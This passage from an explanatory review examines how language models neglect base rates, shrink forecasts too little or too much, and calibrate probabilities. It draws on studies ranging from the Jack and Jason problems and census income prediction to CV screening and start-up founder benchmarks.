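With the neutral description, four of the six models used the base rate correctly. With the computer-science description, they almost ignored it, although it was still in the question. GPT-4o answered 74% when a quarter of the professors were computer scientists and 78% when three-quarters were. These answers cannot both be right. If the first is correct, the second should be 96%, and if the second is correct, the first should be 28%. A nearly conclusive description would justify such similar answers only if they were close to 100%, but the models' answers all lie between 65% and 89%. A description that fitted the humanities had much the same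 effect, with ratios between 1.0 and 1.6.

Li and Rui's remaining experiment also left out the base rate. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large read a description of a graduate student, Adam, that resembled a student of agricultural and veterinary science. They estimated how likely Adam was to be in that field, in business administration or in computer science. Business administration and computer science each have at least four times as many students as agricultural and veterinary science. The models' probabilities correlated at 0.90 or more with their ratings of how closely Adam resembled a student in each field, and at −0.88 or below with the sizes of the fields.

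A strong enough description could justify that pattern, so Li and Rui also asked the models how probable the description was for students inside and outside the field. The answers implied a likelihood ratio near 1. With that ratio, the probabilities should have followed the sizes of the fields, so the models' answers contradicted one another. It is unclear which answers were wrong, because the true likelihood ratio is unknown and a description written to suggest veterinary science may well be more common among people who study it.

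GPT-4o also failed to use consistent base rates. When asked directly, it estimated that 2% to 4% of graduate students study agricultural and veterinary science. When it worked through Adam's case step by step, it used figures between 10% and 30%. Even if every later step followed Bayes' rule, that error would make the forecast several times too high.

Some benchmarks include base-rate questions but don't measure base-rate neglect separately. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B pairs of questions, one with a feature that tends to bias people and one without it. On the judgment questions, the feature shifted the answers by an average of −4.3, −7.7 and −2.7 percentage points respectively. These averages are evidence that the feature biased the answers, but not that the models neglected base rates, because they also include questions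 on anchoring, sunk costs and preference for the status quo, and upward and downward shifts cancel out.

### Have models memorised the problems?

The Jack problem has been in print since 1973, so a language model that answers it correctly may be recalling the answer from its training text. The prompt in the appendix to *Behavioral Economics of AI* repeats the original description of Jack almost word for word. Consistent with memorisation, GPT-4 was right about Jack all 100 times, but its answers about the unfamiliar Jason in Li and Rui's experiment hardly changed with the base rate.

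However, the two tests differ in other ways. Bini and colleagues put both versions of the Jack problem in the same prompt, so the prompt included the change in base rate from 70 engineers to 30. They also repeated the number when they asked for the probability that Jack was "one of the 70 engineers in the sample of 100". Li and Rui gave one base rate at a time and made Jason's description as stereotypical as they could. Any of these differences might explain GPT-4's better performance on the Jack problem.

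Familiarity with a problem also did not guarantee a right answer. Claude 3 Opus got the problem about Jack wrong every time, and GPT-4 failed more than two-thirds of ReHeAT, although about a quarter of the test's questions were published originals. Texts about these problems usually describe the typical human mistake as well as the solution, so a model that has learned them could reproduce either.

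Li and Rui suggest that models memorise methods more than answers. A model trained on many worked probability exercises would learn to recognise an exercise and fill in the numbers. Changing a single word of the Jason question, such as "indicate" to "compute", could reverse the bias, which fits this explanation. If they are right, a model may do well on problems that look like textbook exercises but still neglect the base rate when a manager asks about an applicant in ordinary language.

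In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on newly generated questions, whose answers the models could not have memorised. They gave the models lists of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. Each case had zero, one, three or five yes-or-no features. With no features, the right answer is the base rate in the list, and with one feature it is the rate among cases that match the new one. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on, performed perfectly on the zero-feature and one-feature versions.

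Errors appeared with three features and grew with five. The true probability depended only on how many features a case had, which the models had to work out from the list. The errors were smaller when the researchers rescored the answers against the outcome rate among cases with exactly the same features, so the models may have been looking for exact matches.

If the models were relying on exact matches, they were shrinking too little. The list contained 50 cases for each number of features. Two of five features can be present in ten combinations, so only about five cases match any one combination. If the true probability is 30%, a rate based on five cases is typically wrong by about 20 percentage points. A sound forecast would be most of the way from that rate toward the rate in the larger group.

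These results are good evidence that recent models can find and use a base rate in data. But the task contains nothing like a stereotype that could lead a model to neglect the base rate. The models given the Jack, Jason and ReHeAT questions were all released by 2024. The newest models in any of these studies, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are older than the GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 that Jhang tested. The good results of newer models on generated data therefore do not establish how they would answer the question about Jason.

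### Separating the base rate from the evidence

A wrong forecast may give too little weight to the base rate, too much weight to the cue, or both. The economist David Grether proposed an equation that separates the two:

log posterior odds = *a* × log likelihood ratio + *b* × log prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the cue, which come from the base rate, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Under Bayes' rule, *a* and *b* both equal 1. If *b* is below 1, the forecaster is neglecting the base rate. If *a* is below 1, the forecaster is under-updating, or moving less in response to evidence than Bayes' rule requires, and if *a* is above 1, the forecaster is overreacting to the evidence.

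In the earlier example of released prisoners, the base rate is 20% and the cue has a likelihood ratio of 2. The prior odds are 1/4, so the equation gives posterior odds of 2^*a* × (1/4)^*b*.

| Weight on the cue (*a*) | Weight on the base rate (*b*) | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33% | None |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | Base-rate neglect |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | Overreaction to the cue |
| 0.5 | 1 | 26% | Under-updating |
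| 0.5 | 0.5 | 41% | Both weights too low |

Under-updating alone leaves the forecast too close to the base rate, so it is a form of excessive shrinkage. When the weights *a* and *b* are equally low, the forecast moves toward 50% whatever the base rate is, which is hedging. A forecast of 50% can result from either base-rate neglect or overreaction to the cue, so a single answer isn't enough to tell them apart. To estimate both weights, a researcher has to vary both the base rate and the strength of the cue.

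Li and Rui varied only the base rate, so the likelihood ratio of Jason's description cancels. The weight *b* is then the logarithm of the observed ratio of odds divided by the logarithm of the correct ratio. For the computer-science description, *b* was 0.08 for GPT-4, 0.10 for GPT-4o, 0.19 for Llama 3 70B, 0.22 for Mistral Large, 0.24 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.43 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It was 0.41 for people in the older experiments, so five of the six models neglected the base rate more than people did.

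With the neutral description, by contrast, *b* was about 1 for four of the models and only 0.48 for people. A model's *b* therefore depends on the description. Averaging over many kinds of question could suggest that these models neglect base rates moderately, when they used the base rate fully with one description and hardly at all with the other.

### How far models move

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested base models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with up to about 15 billion parameters. In one example, a speaker who has been discussing literature begins to name a favourite author. The researchers measured the token probabilities of names such as William Shakespeare and Jane Austen, then added a remark that the speaker prefers "social observers" and measured the probabilities again.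 To find the likelihood ratio, they measured how probable the remark was after each author's name.

Across 6,460 comparisons, the models usually moved in the right direction, but every model moved too little. For ten models of different sizes, the slope of actual movement on expected movement, which corresponds to *a*, was between 0.30 and 0.48. With a slope of 0.48, a remark with a likelihood ratio of 4 changes the odds only about as much as a remark with a ratio of 2 should. In most families, the larger models had slopes closer to 1, and their movements correlated more closely with the expected ones.

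The likelihood ratios in this test came from the models themselves, so it measures the consistency of their probabilities, not their accuracy. The method may also exaggerate the under-updating. If the probability of a whole sentence is a noisy measure of how strong a model takes the evidence to be, the slope will fall below 1 even for a model that updates perfectly, just as noise in an interview lowers its validity. Imran and colleagues suspect that the low slopes are related to the evidence sentences, which were much less probable than the names.

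Another updating test found the opposite error. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models searched for the best combination of experimental conditions and received results in batches. A separate language model read their written reasoning and estimated how probable they considered each option. A Bayesian's total movement in beliefs should on average match the fall in uncertainty. All the models' beliefs moved more than that, and the models had dropped most of their prior expectations after the first batch. This could reflect an *a* above 1 or a *b* below 1. The estimates also depend on how well one model can infer probabilities from another's prose.

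Court cases are closer to what a parole board sees. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) divided trial records from London's Old Bailey into separate pieces of evidence. They gave the evidence in three rounds to six models playing the court: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Without instructions on how to update, the larger models' probabilities of guilt correlated moderately with estimates from Bayes' rule, and the smaller models' correlated less well.

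A correlation cannot show under-updating, because forecasts that move half as far as they should can still correlate perfectly with the correct forecasts. The Bayesian estimates were also approximate. They relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of how strongly each piece of evidence pointed to guilt, although human raters largely agreed with those ratings.

The order of the evidence also mattered. All six models convicted more often when the evidence most favourable to the prosecution came first, even when they were told to follow Bayes' rule. A difference after the first round is reasonable, because the court has heard different evidence, but the order should not matter once it has heard everything. Bessis and colleagues also found order effects when GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated guilt in six simplified Polish criminal cases, though the effects were weaker in GPT-5.2. In Grether's terms, *a* depends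 on where a piece of evidence appears in the file, so two prisoners with identical records could receive different forecasts if the pages were in a different order.

### GPT-5 compared with people

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) tested whether people and GPT-5 gave logically consistent probabilities for political events. People sometimes judged two events together to be more likely than either event alone, which is impossible. GPT-5 made only milder conjunction errors, judging the two together to be more likely than one of the events but not the other. GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite almost always added up to 100%, while people's often did not.

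GPT-5 was more coherent by this standard, but a forecaster can be coherent without using the base rate. For example, someone who gave every prisoner a 50% chance of reoffending and a 50% chance of not reoffending would satisfy the rule about opposites, whatever the base rate.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 and many other models with 46 people in a game. One of four buttons was biased and showed red 90% of the time, while the other three showed red half the time. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then guessed which one was biased. Each red result makes the pressed button 1.8 times as likely to be the biased one, relative to any other button, and each green result makes it a fifth as likely.

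People guessed correctly in about 61% of games, compared with 68% for the best possible strategy. GPT-5 mini, among the best models, did about as well as people. Longer reasoning helped mainly with drawing conclusions from the results, and less with choosing which button to press. Given the results it had seen, the button GPT-5 guessed after 15 rounds had on average a 52% chance of being the biased one without extended reasoning, and an 80% chance with it. The game cannot show how GPT-5 or people use base rates, because all four buttons were equally likely to be the biased one at the start.

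### Why the results differ

The studies measured different weights. The Jason experiment measures *b* but cannot measure *a*. Imran and colleagues subtracted the full log prior odds before calculating how far a model had updated, which in effect sets *b* to 1, so their test could not detect base-rate neglect. In the button game, the prior odds between any two buttons are even, so their logarithm is zero and *b* drops out of the equation. The same model could therefore ignore the base rate in one test and under-update in another without contradiction. Howe and colleagues found both errors in people.

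Models may also overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, as the people whom Augenblick and colleagues tested did. If so, a single straight line fitted to evidence of all strengths could have a slope below 1 even though the models overreact to the weakest cues. The low slopes that Imran and colleagues found therefore don't guarantee that a model will be cautious about an essay or an interview score. When evidence is conclusive, its likelihood ratio is infinite and the base rate has no influence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) replicated an earlier experiment with people, and in one of its studies 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite.

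Another difference between the studies is that Imran and colleagues tested only base models, while Li and Rui tested instruction-tuned ones. Li and Rui conjecture that this later training contributes to the neglect. In one common method, a model learns from pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. This rewards attention to the features that distinguish the two, regardless of how common each kind of answer is. A good test of the conjecture would be to give the same model the Jason problem before and after such training. If the conjecture is right, *b* should fall.

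Whether a model writes out its reasoning also makes a large difference. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 made poor decisions in Sun and colleagues' task even when there were no features or only one. Most of the loss came from decisions that did not match the probabilities it had stated. When the researchers told it the probability, it still chose the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time, but it did so reliably with reasoning turned on. A model can therefore state a sound forecast about an applicant and then make a recommendation that does not follow from it.

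The tests also differ in where the base rate comes from. Sun and colleagues gave the models a list to calculate it from, and Li and Rui stated it in the Jason problem. In Adam's case, the models had to supply it themselves. A manager who pastes a CV into a chat window and asks how the applicant will perform is giving the model a task much like Adam's case. The prompt contains a description but no base rate, and nothing in the wording suggests a probability exercise.

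## Probabilities that models give for real people in census data

Researchers can check forecasts like the one the manager asked for by having a model make thousands of them about real people whose outcomes are on record. Cruz and colleagues did this with US census records and released the tests as a software package called folktexts. The 17 models they tested all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results describe an older generation.

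This kind of test works only if the facts in the prompt leave the outcome uncertain. A forecaster who knew everything would give the right answer to a quiz question a probability of 100%, so a model that always sounds certain will look well calibrated on a quiz as long as it is nearly always right. But two electricians with the same age, education and working hours may have incomes on opposite sides of $50,000, and the best forecast for both is the share of similar people who earn more than that. If the share is 60%, a forecast of 95% is wrong however much the model knows about electricians. Researchers can also withhold facts, which makes the outcome less certain and should move a sound forecast toward the base rate.

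### Income from ten facts

The main test used the 2018 American Community Survey. The prompt described the person as a participant in a survey of US residents that year and listed ten facts: age, sex, race, place of birth, marital status, education, occupation, type of employer, weekly working hours and place in the household. The model had to say whether the person's income was above $50,000. The test set contained 160,000 workers, 37% of whom earned more than that. The prompt did not include this percentage, so the models had to supply the base rate themselves, as they did for the graduate student Adam.

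For comparison, the researchers fitted two conventional statistical models to 1.5 million other census records. The better one, which combines many small decision trees, was almost perfectly calibrated, but its predictions of whether a person earned more than $50,000 were still wrong for 18% of people. That is roughly how much uncertainty the ten facts leave. The language models were given no examples with known incomes.

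The last two rows of the table follow from the 37% base rate by arithmetic, and the others are the published results.

| Forecaster | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base, multiple choice | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned, multiple choice | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned, written number | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.84 |
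| GPT-4o mini, multiple choice | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o mini, written number | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Decision trees | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| 37% for everyone | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 50% for everyone | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With multiple-choice answers, 14 of the 17 language models ranked people better than the logistic regression did. Taken at face value, the probabilities from eight of the 17 still had a worse Brier score than a forecast of 37% for everyone, even though those probabilities contained real information about individuals.

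### What instruction tuning changes

Cruz and colleagues measured how under-confident base models were and how over-confident instruction-tuned models were. For each person, they took the answer to which a model gave the highest probability. They then averaged those probabilities and subtracted the share of answers that were right, so a negative score means under-confidence. The base version of Llama 3 70B scored −0.07 and the instruction-tuned version scored +0.22. Both versions were right about 70% of the time, so their average confidence must have been about 63% and 91%. Both had an AUC of 0.86, so instruction tuning made the model much more confident without making it any better at telling high earners from low earners.

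Calibration error rose with instruction tuning in six of the eight pairs of models. The exceptions were Yi 34B, where it fell from 0.25 to 0.19, and Mixtral 8x7B, where it hardly changed. The two instruction-tuned Gemma models did worst, because they gave nearly everyone a high probability of earning more than $50,000.

Instruction tuning likely makes the probabilities extreme because it teaches a model to choose the single best answer. The token probability then measures how firmly the model would choose that answer rather than the chance that the answer is true.

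*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports this account. In that study, models had to produce random answers with stated frequencies. In three model families, the instruction-tuned version matched those frequencies less closely than the base version, with an additional 15% to 34% of the probability in the wrong place. Further training on computer code did not have this effect. Li and Rui suspected that training on preferred and rejected answers contributes to base-rate neglect. That kind of training can't be the whole cause of the extreme probabilities, because the effect also appeared in Mistral, one of the three families, whose developers describe a process that doesn't include it.

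*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Instruction tuning raised calibration error by 13.1% on average, and putting the prompt in the chat format raised it by another 2.7%.

### Asking for a number

When Cruz and colleagues asked for a probability between 0 and 1, calibration error on the income task fell for eight of the nine instruction-tuned models. GPT-4o mini showed the most useful improvement. Its error fell from 0.24 to 0.05, and its Brier score of 0.16 was better than the logistic regression's. AUC fell slightly, perhaps because the models wrote only a few different numbers, which produced tied forecasts. Among the base models, calibration error fell in five cases and rose in three.

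GPT-4o mini's result on income did not carry over to other outcomes. The researchers ran four more tests on the same survey, and the written numbers had these calibration errors:

| Outcome | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| In employment | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Changed address in the past year | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Commute longer than 20 minutes | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
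| Has public health insurance | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

All three models are instruction-tuned. GPT-4o mini did best of the three on income but worst on employment, address changes and commutes. Calibration also differed by race in some models.

The address question is the closest of the five to a forecast from weak cues. It concerned people aged 18 to 35, about 27% of whom had moved. The prompt listed 20 facts, but the logistic regression reached an AUC of only 0.61 with them. In the multiple-choice version, GPT-4o mini and three other instruction-tuned models had an accuracy of 73% and a calibration error of about 0.26. These figures imply that the models gave almost everyone a near-zero probability of having moved.

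Written numbers from Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B were far better. Both had a Brier score of 0.20, almost exactly what a forecaster would get by giving everyone 27%, and their AUCs were 0.52 and 0.54. A forecaster who can't tell movers from stayers should give everyone that same probability. However, Llama's error of 0.25 on income makes it doubtful that the model had a general ability to shrink forecasts toward base rates. GPT-4o mini's written numbers had an AUC of 0.49, so they contained no information about who had moved, yet they were far from the base rate.

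### Adding facts two at a time

Cruz and colleagues also varied the amount of evidence, first giving Mixtral 8x7B only a person's place of birth and race, then adding two facts at a time until it had all ten. Both versions of the model gave less confident forecasts when they had fewer facts, as they should. But the standard deviation of the forecasts stayed between 2 and 6 percentage points for the base model and between 16 and 41 for the instruction-tuned model.

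Forecasts should vary |*r*| times as much as outcomes, and the base model's varied far less. With a base rate of 37%, the outcomes have a standard deviation of 48 points, or a variance of 0.233. The Brier score of calibrated forecasts equals the variance of the outcomes minus the variance of the forecasts. The decision trees were calibrated and scored 0.13, so their forecasts had a variance of about 0.233 − 0.13 = 0.103, or a standard deviation of 32 points. Good forecasts from all ten facts should vary about that much, but the base model's varied by at most 6 points.

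When the instruction-tuned model was given only a person's birthplace and race, its forecasts varied by at least 16 points. That much variation would be right only if forecasts from those two facts had a correlation of 0.33 or more with the outcome, which is improbable. The model shrank its forecasts toward the base rate when the evidence was weak, but probably by much less than it should have.

Imran and colleagues found under-updating in base models, while Li and Rui found base-rate neglect in instruction-tuned ones. Base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model differ in the same way in the census data, which helps to reconcile the two findings.

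When the researchers repeated the exercise with other Llama and Mistral models, rankings improved with each added pair of facts. The base models' calibration tended to get worse, as one would expect if their forecasts stay near 50% regardless of the facts. Staying near 50% adds little calibration error when the facts reveal little, but more once they would justify forecasts of 10% or 90%. The Mixtral test used multiple-choice probabilities, so it doesn't show how written numbers, which a manager is more likely to ask for, would change with fewer facts.

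### Why 50% is the wrong place to cluster

The base models' forecasts cluster around 50%, which looks modest but is too high. When the facts about a person don't help predict their income, the right forecast is 37%. A forecast of 50% is 13 points higher and makes the odds of a high income 1.7 times what they should be.

The income test hardly penalises this mistake. If a forecaster gives everyone the same probability, the Brier score exceeds the best possible constant score by the squared distance from the base rate:

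(0.50 − 0.37)² = 0.017

For the address question, the penalty is (0.50 − 0.27)² = 0.053, about three times as large, and it would be even larger for a rarer outcome.

The measure of under-confidence doesn't help here either, because it compares confidence with accuracy and doesn't use the base rate. A forecaster who gave everyone a 49% chance of a high income would in effect be predicting "not high" with 51% confidence. That prediction would be right 63% of the time, so the forecaster would count as under-confident. If the forecaster gave everyone a 51% chance instead, the prediction would become "high", with the same confidence but only 37% accuracy, and the forecaster would count as over-confident. Yet the two sets of forecasts are almost identical, and both are too high, because only 37% of the people have a high income.

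### Other datasets

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, used the same software on 31 datasets, including social surveys, medical records and flight delays. They expanded the original 31 tasks to 316 by hiding other columns and asking the model to predict them. They tested instruction-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and took the forecasts from the token probabilities of multiple-choice answers. Across the original tasks, the median calibration error was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama.

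The errors sometimes differed from the kind that Cruz and colleagues had reported. A calibration curve plots the observed frequency of an outcome against the forecast, and perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. If forecasts are too extreme, the curve crosses the diagonal, because low forecasts are too low and high ones too high. Ren and colleagues found many curves that lay entirely on one side of the diagonal, which means that nearly all the forecasts for a task were too high or nearly all were too low. The models had often ranked the cases well despite this error. The forecaster in the prisoner example, who ignored the base rate, made a similar error, and it did not show up in the calibration slope.

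One possible cause is that the models don't know the base rates. *OpenEstimate* (2025) asked frontier models to estimate real population statistics and found that they often did no better than estimates from a handful of people drawn at random. An estimate from five people is typically off by about 22 points when the true rate is 37%.

Ren and colleagues present their finding as contradicting earlier reports of overconfidence, but both errors can occur together. GPT-4o mini's average AUC was 0.84 on the tasks where its forecasts had a standard deviation of at least 40 points, compared with 0.72 over all tasks. Forecasts therefore varied more where the model could rank cases better, which is a good sign. But if half the cases have the outcome, a standard deviation of 40 points is justified only if the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is 0.8, and an AUC of 0.84 usually corresponds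 to a correlation nearer 0.6. The forecasts were probably too spread out even on the model's best tasks.

How well a model predicted one outcome was also a poor guide to how well it predicted another from the same dataset. For GPT-4o mini, 81% of the variation in AUC was between tasks within a dataset. That share fell to 47% when the researchers divided each AUC by that of a conventional model trained on the data, so much of the variation reflects how predictable each column is. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) found similar unevenness when it estimated how many training cases a conventional algorithm would need to match a language model. For drinking, a random forest would need at least 41. For smoking, the test could not rule out that an algorithm trained on one case would outperform the language model.

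### Newer models

Few results on the census tasks are available for current models, partly because the multiple-choice method needs token probabilities. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) notes that, among proprietary models, only OpenAI's return them. The documentation for the software, socialfoundations' *Folktexts*, describes support for reasoning models as experimental.

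Researchers can ask any model to write a probability as a number, and this also seems to be the better method. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) had GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and two other models forecast events, and compared their written probabilities with the share of yes answers when a model was asked for a yes or no ten times. Counting answers gave much lower accuracy and did not reliably improve calibration.

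At least one newer model still gives extreme token probabilities. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, with reasoning turned off, on judgments about research pitches. GPT-5.5's calibration error was 0.63, which is lower than GPT-5.2's 0.70 but still very large.

Some frontier models did better on the average level of their forecasts in *VRLLM* (2026), which had them score 10,000 transactions for a rare outcome without any training examples. The three best models gave average scores between 0.06 and 0.11, close to the true rate. Models that hedged toward 50% would have averaged higher. However, the test used transactions rather than people, and a correct average doesn't show that the scores were correctly spread around it. All the models also fell well short of what the application required.

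Many newer tests can't detect shrinkage. For example, *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Qwen3 and GLM-4.7 Flash on dozens of datasets, but it balanced the classes, which sets the base rate at 50%, and scored only the models' ranking.

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) tested how well GPT-4.1 could estimate the chance that real learners would get the next step of a problem right. The model's forecasts were too high by 33 percentage points on average. When the researchers supplied more context, the overestimate grew to 47 points, while the AUC rose only from 0.53 to 0.57. Because the model could barely tell the learners apart, it should have given nearly all of them the average success rate.

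## Hiring, admissions and parole

Employers, colleges and parole boards rely on forecasts about individuals. Researchers have spent decades measuring how well the usual cues predict outcomes, which shows roughly how far a forecast should move from the group average. There is less evidence about how language models use the same cues, and only some of it compares the models' forecasts with outcomes.

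### What interviews are worth

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions and the interviewers rate the answers on a fixed scale. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, estimated the validity of these interviews at 0.42, the highest of the methods they compared. They estimated 0.31 for tests of cognitive ability and 0.19 for unstructured interviews, in which interviewers ask whatever they like.

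If performance ratings average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, and an applicant scores 2 standard deviations above average in an interview, the forecast rating should be about 78 points if the interview was structured and about 74 if it was unstructured.

These estimates are disputed. Employers observe job performance only for the people they hire, whose interview scores vary less than those of all applicants. This lowers the observed correlation between scores and performance, so researchers adjust it upward. A review by Schmidt and Hunter (1998) estimated validity at 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. Sackett and colleagues argue that many of the adjustments were too large, especially in studies of people already in the job. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied that leaving the adjustment out of those studies understates validity. But even with a validity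 of 0.38, a forecast from an unstructured interview should be less than two-fifths as far from the average as the interview score is.

Interviews can also make forecasts worse. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) had students predict two peers' grade point averages for one semester. The students received background information about both peers, including earlier grades, but interviewed only one. Their predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.61 without an interview and at 0.31 with one. Earlier grades alone correlated at 0.65, so the interview led students to rely less on a good predictor and more on a poor one.

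In one experiment with students, some interviewees secretly used a random rule to answer the questions. Interviewers formed impressions just as confidently from random answers as from real ones. Other students who were told about the options said they would rather have a random interview than none. Running the same experiment with a language model that reads interview transcripts would show whether the model gives weight to meaningless answers.

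### Tests of CV screening

Researchers who audit language models as CV screeners seldom know how well applicants would have done the job, especially those who were rejected. They therefore write CVs so that they know in advance which candidate is better qualified. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) generated CVs that met exactly the stated requirements of 186 job descriptions. They then made worse versions by removing one to three of the required qualifications and better versions by adding one to three preferred ones. Nine models compared pairs of CVs and could pick a candidate or decline to choose.

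Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better-qualified candidate in 96% of pairs on average, and GPT-5 in about 94%. When the CVs differed by only one qualification, accuracy fell to 83% or 90% for GPT-5, depending on which model had written the CVs, and to 44% or 50% for Llama 3.3 70B. Most models erred mainly by failing to choose a candidate. On anonymised CVs that people had posted online, the success rate was 9 percentage points lower on average.

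Castleman and colleagues call this success rate "criterion validity", but it is not a correlation with job performance. The rate also depends only on the order of the candidates. A model that predicts performance ratings of 95 and 30 for two applicants scores the same as one that predicts 71 and 70. If the cues are weak, the forecasts of 71 and 70 are much more likely to be sound.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used a similar method to see how far scores move when qualifications change. They wrote 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India and gave them to four open-weight models. On a scale from 0 to 100, MiniMax-M3 gave a backend software engineer an average score of 72.0. The score fell to 59.5 when they removed three required qualifications from the CV and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. Yet the model shortlisted every version when asked for a yes or no.

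The experiment did not measure how much worse people without those qualifications do the job, so it cannot show whether a 12.5-point drop is too large. Scores also aren't comparable across models. The cutoff that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 but 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B.

Some of the variation was noise. When Nemotron-3-Ultra compared two CVs, it picked the stronger one 58% more often if that CV came second. GPT-OSS-120B scored one CV at 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and at 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy, although Roy and colleagues found no significant difference between surname groups overall. A forecast based on such a noisy score should shrink further toward the average.

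Neither study compares a model's scores with later performance. Castleman and colleagues describe success on their test as necessary but not sufficient, and Roy and colleagues say hiring outcomes are outside their scope. No published study appears to have compared a language model's forecasts of job performance with how applicants later performed, so it is unknown whether models shrink those forecasts enough.

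### Start-up founders

Start-ups are a related case with known outcomes. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) contains 9,000 anonymised profiles of company founders, mostly in the United States. The profiles cover education, earlier jobs, and earlier companies that the founder had sold or taken public. Founders counted as successful if their latest company was worth more than $500 million when it was sold or went public, or if it raised more than that from investors. By this definition, 810 founders (9%) succeeded.

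Most founders' profiles give little reason to move far from the 9% base rate. In *When Career Data Runs Out*, Ihlamur (2026) found success rates of 22.8% among founders with one earlier sale or flotation and 60.0% among those with two. Those rates correspond to likelihood ratios of about 3 and 15. But 84% of the successful founders had no such record, and the data hardly distinguished them from founders who failed. Ihlamur's statistical model, built from 28 features, identified 73 of the 405 successes in a test set and wrongly flagged 151 founders who failed. Adding features that Claude Haiku had extracted from written versions of the profiles did not help.

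Chen and colleagues asked nine language models to predict which founders would succeed. They report the share of successful founders each model identified and the share of its positive predictions that were correct. Those figures imply the following approximate counts.

| Model | Founders predicted to succeed | Number who did | Share who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42 | 24 | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 64 | 35 | 55% |
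| o3 | 134 | 57 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 182 | 68 | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 275 | 82 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 449 | 131 | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2,330 | 394 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,770 | 478 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4,440 | 560 | 13% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted success for about a hundred times as many founders as DeepSeek-V3 from the same profiles. If a prediction of success means "more likely than not", its predictions imply at least 2,220 successes, nearly three times the true number. Only 13% of the founders it predicted would succeed did so, compared with 9% of all founders. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 predicted success for very few founders, and slightly more than half of those succeeded.

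The models may have used different cutoffs, however. Chen and colleagues rank them by F0.5, which combines the share of named founders who succeeded with the share of successful founders who were named, and gives more weight to the first. The highest score was 0.25. A forecaster with that score would improve it by naming any founder whose chance of success exceeded 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%. A model with sound probabilities could therefore name more or fewer founders depending on the goal. The three models that named the most founders still seem to have named too many by this standard, because fewer than 20% of the founders they named succeeded.

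Yes-or-no answers also don't show whether a model shrinks its forecasts. GPT-5 rejected 8,936 founders, and it would have rejected them whether it put their chances at 9% or 40%.

The benchmark's base rate is higher than the real one, which Chen and colleagues put at 1.9% for newly funded start-ups. GPT-4o picked 16.2% of the successful founders as successful and 3.9% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 4.2. In the benchmark, 29% of the founders it picked had succeeded. At the real base rate, that share would be about 7% if the likelihood ratio stayed the same.

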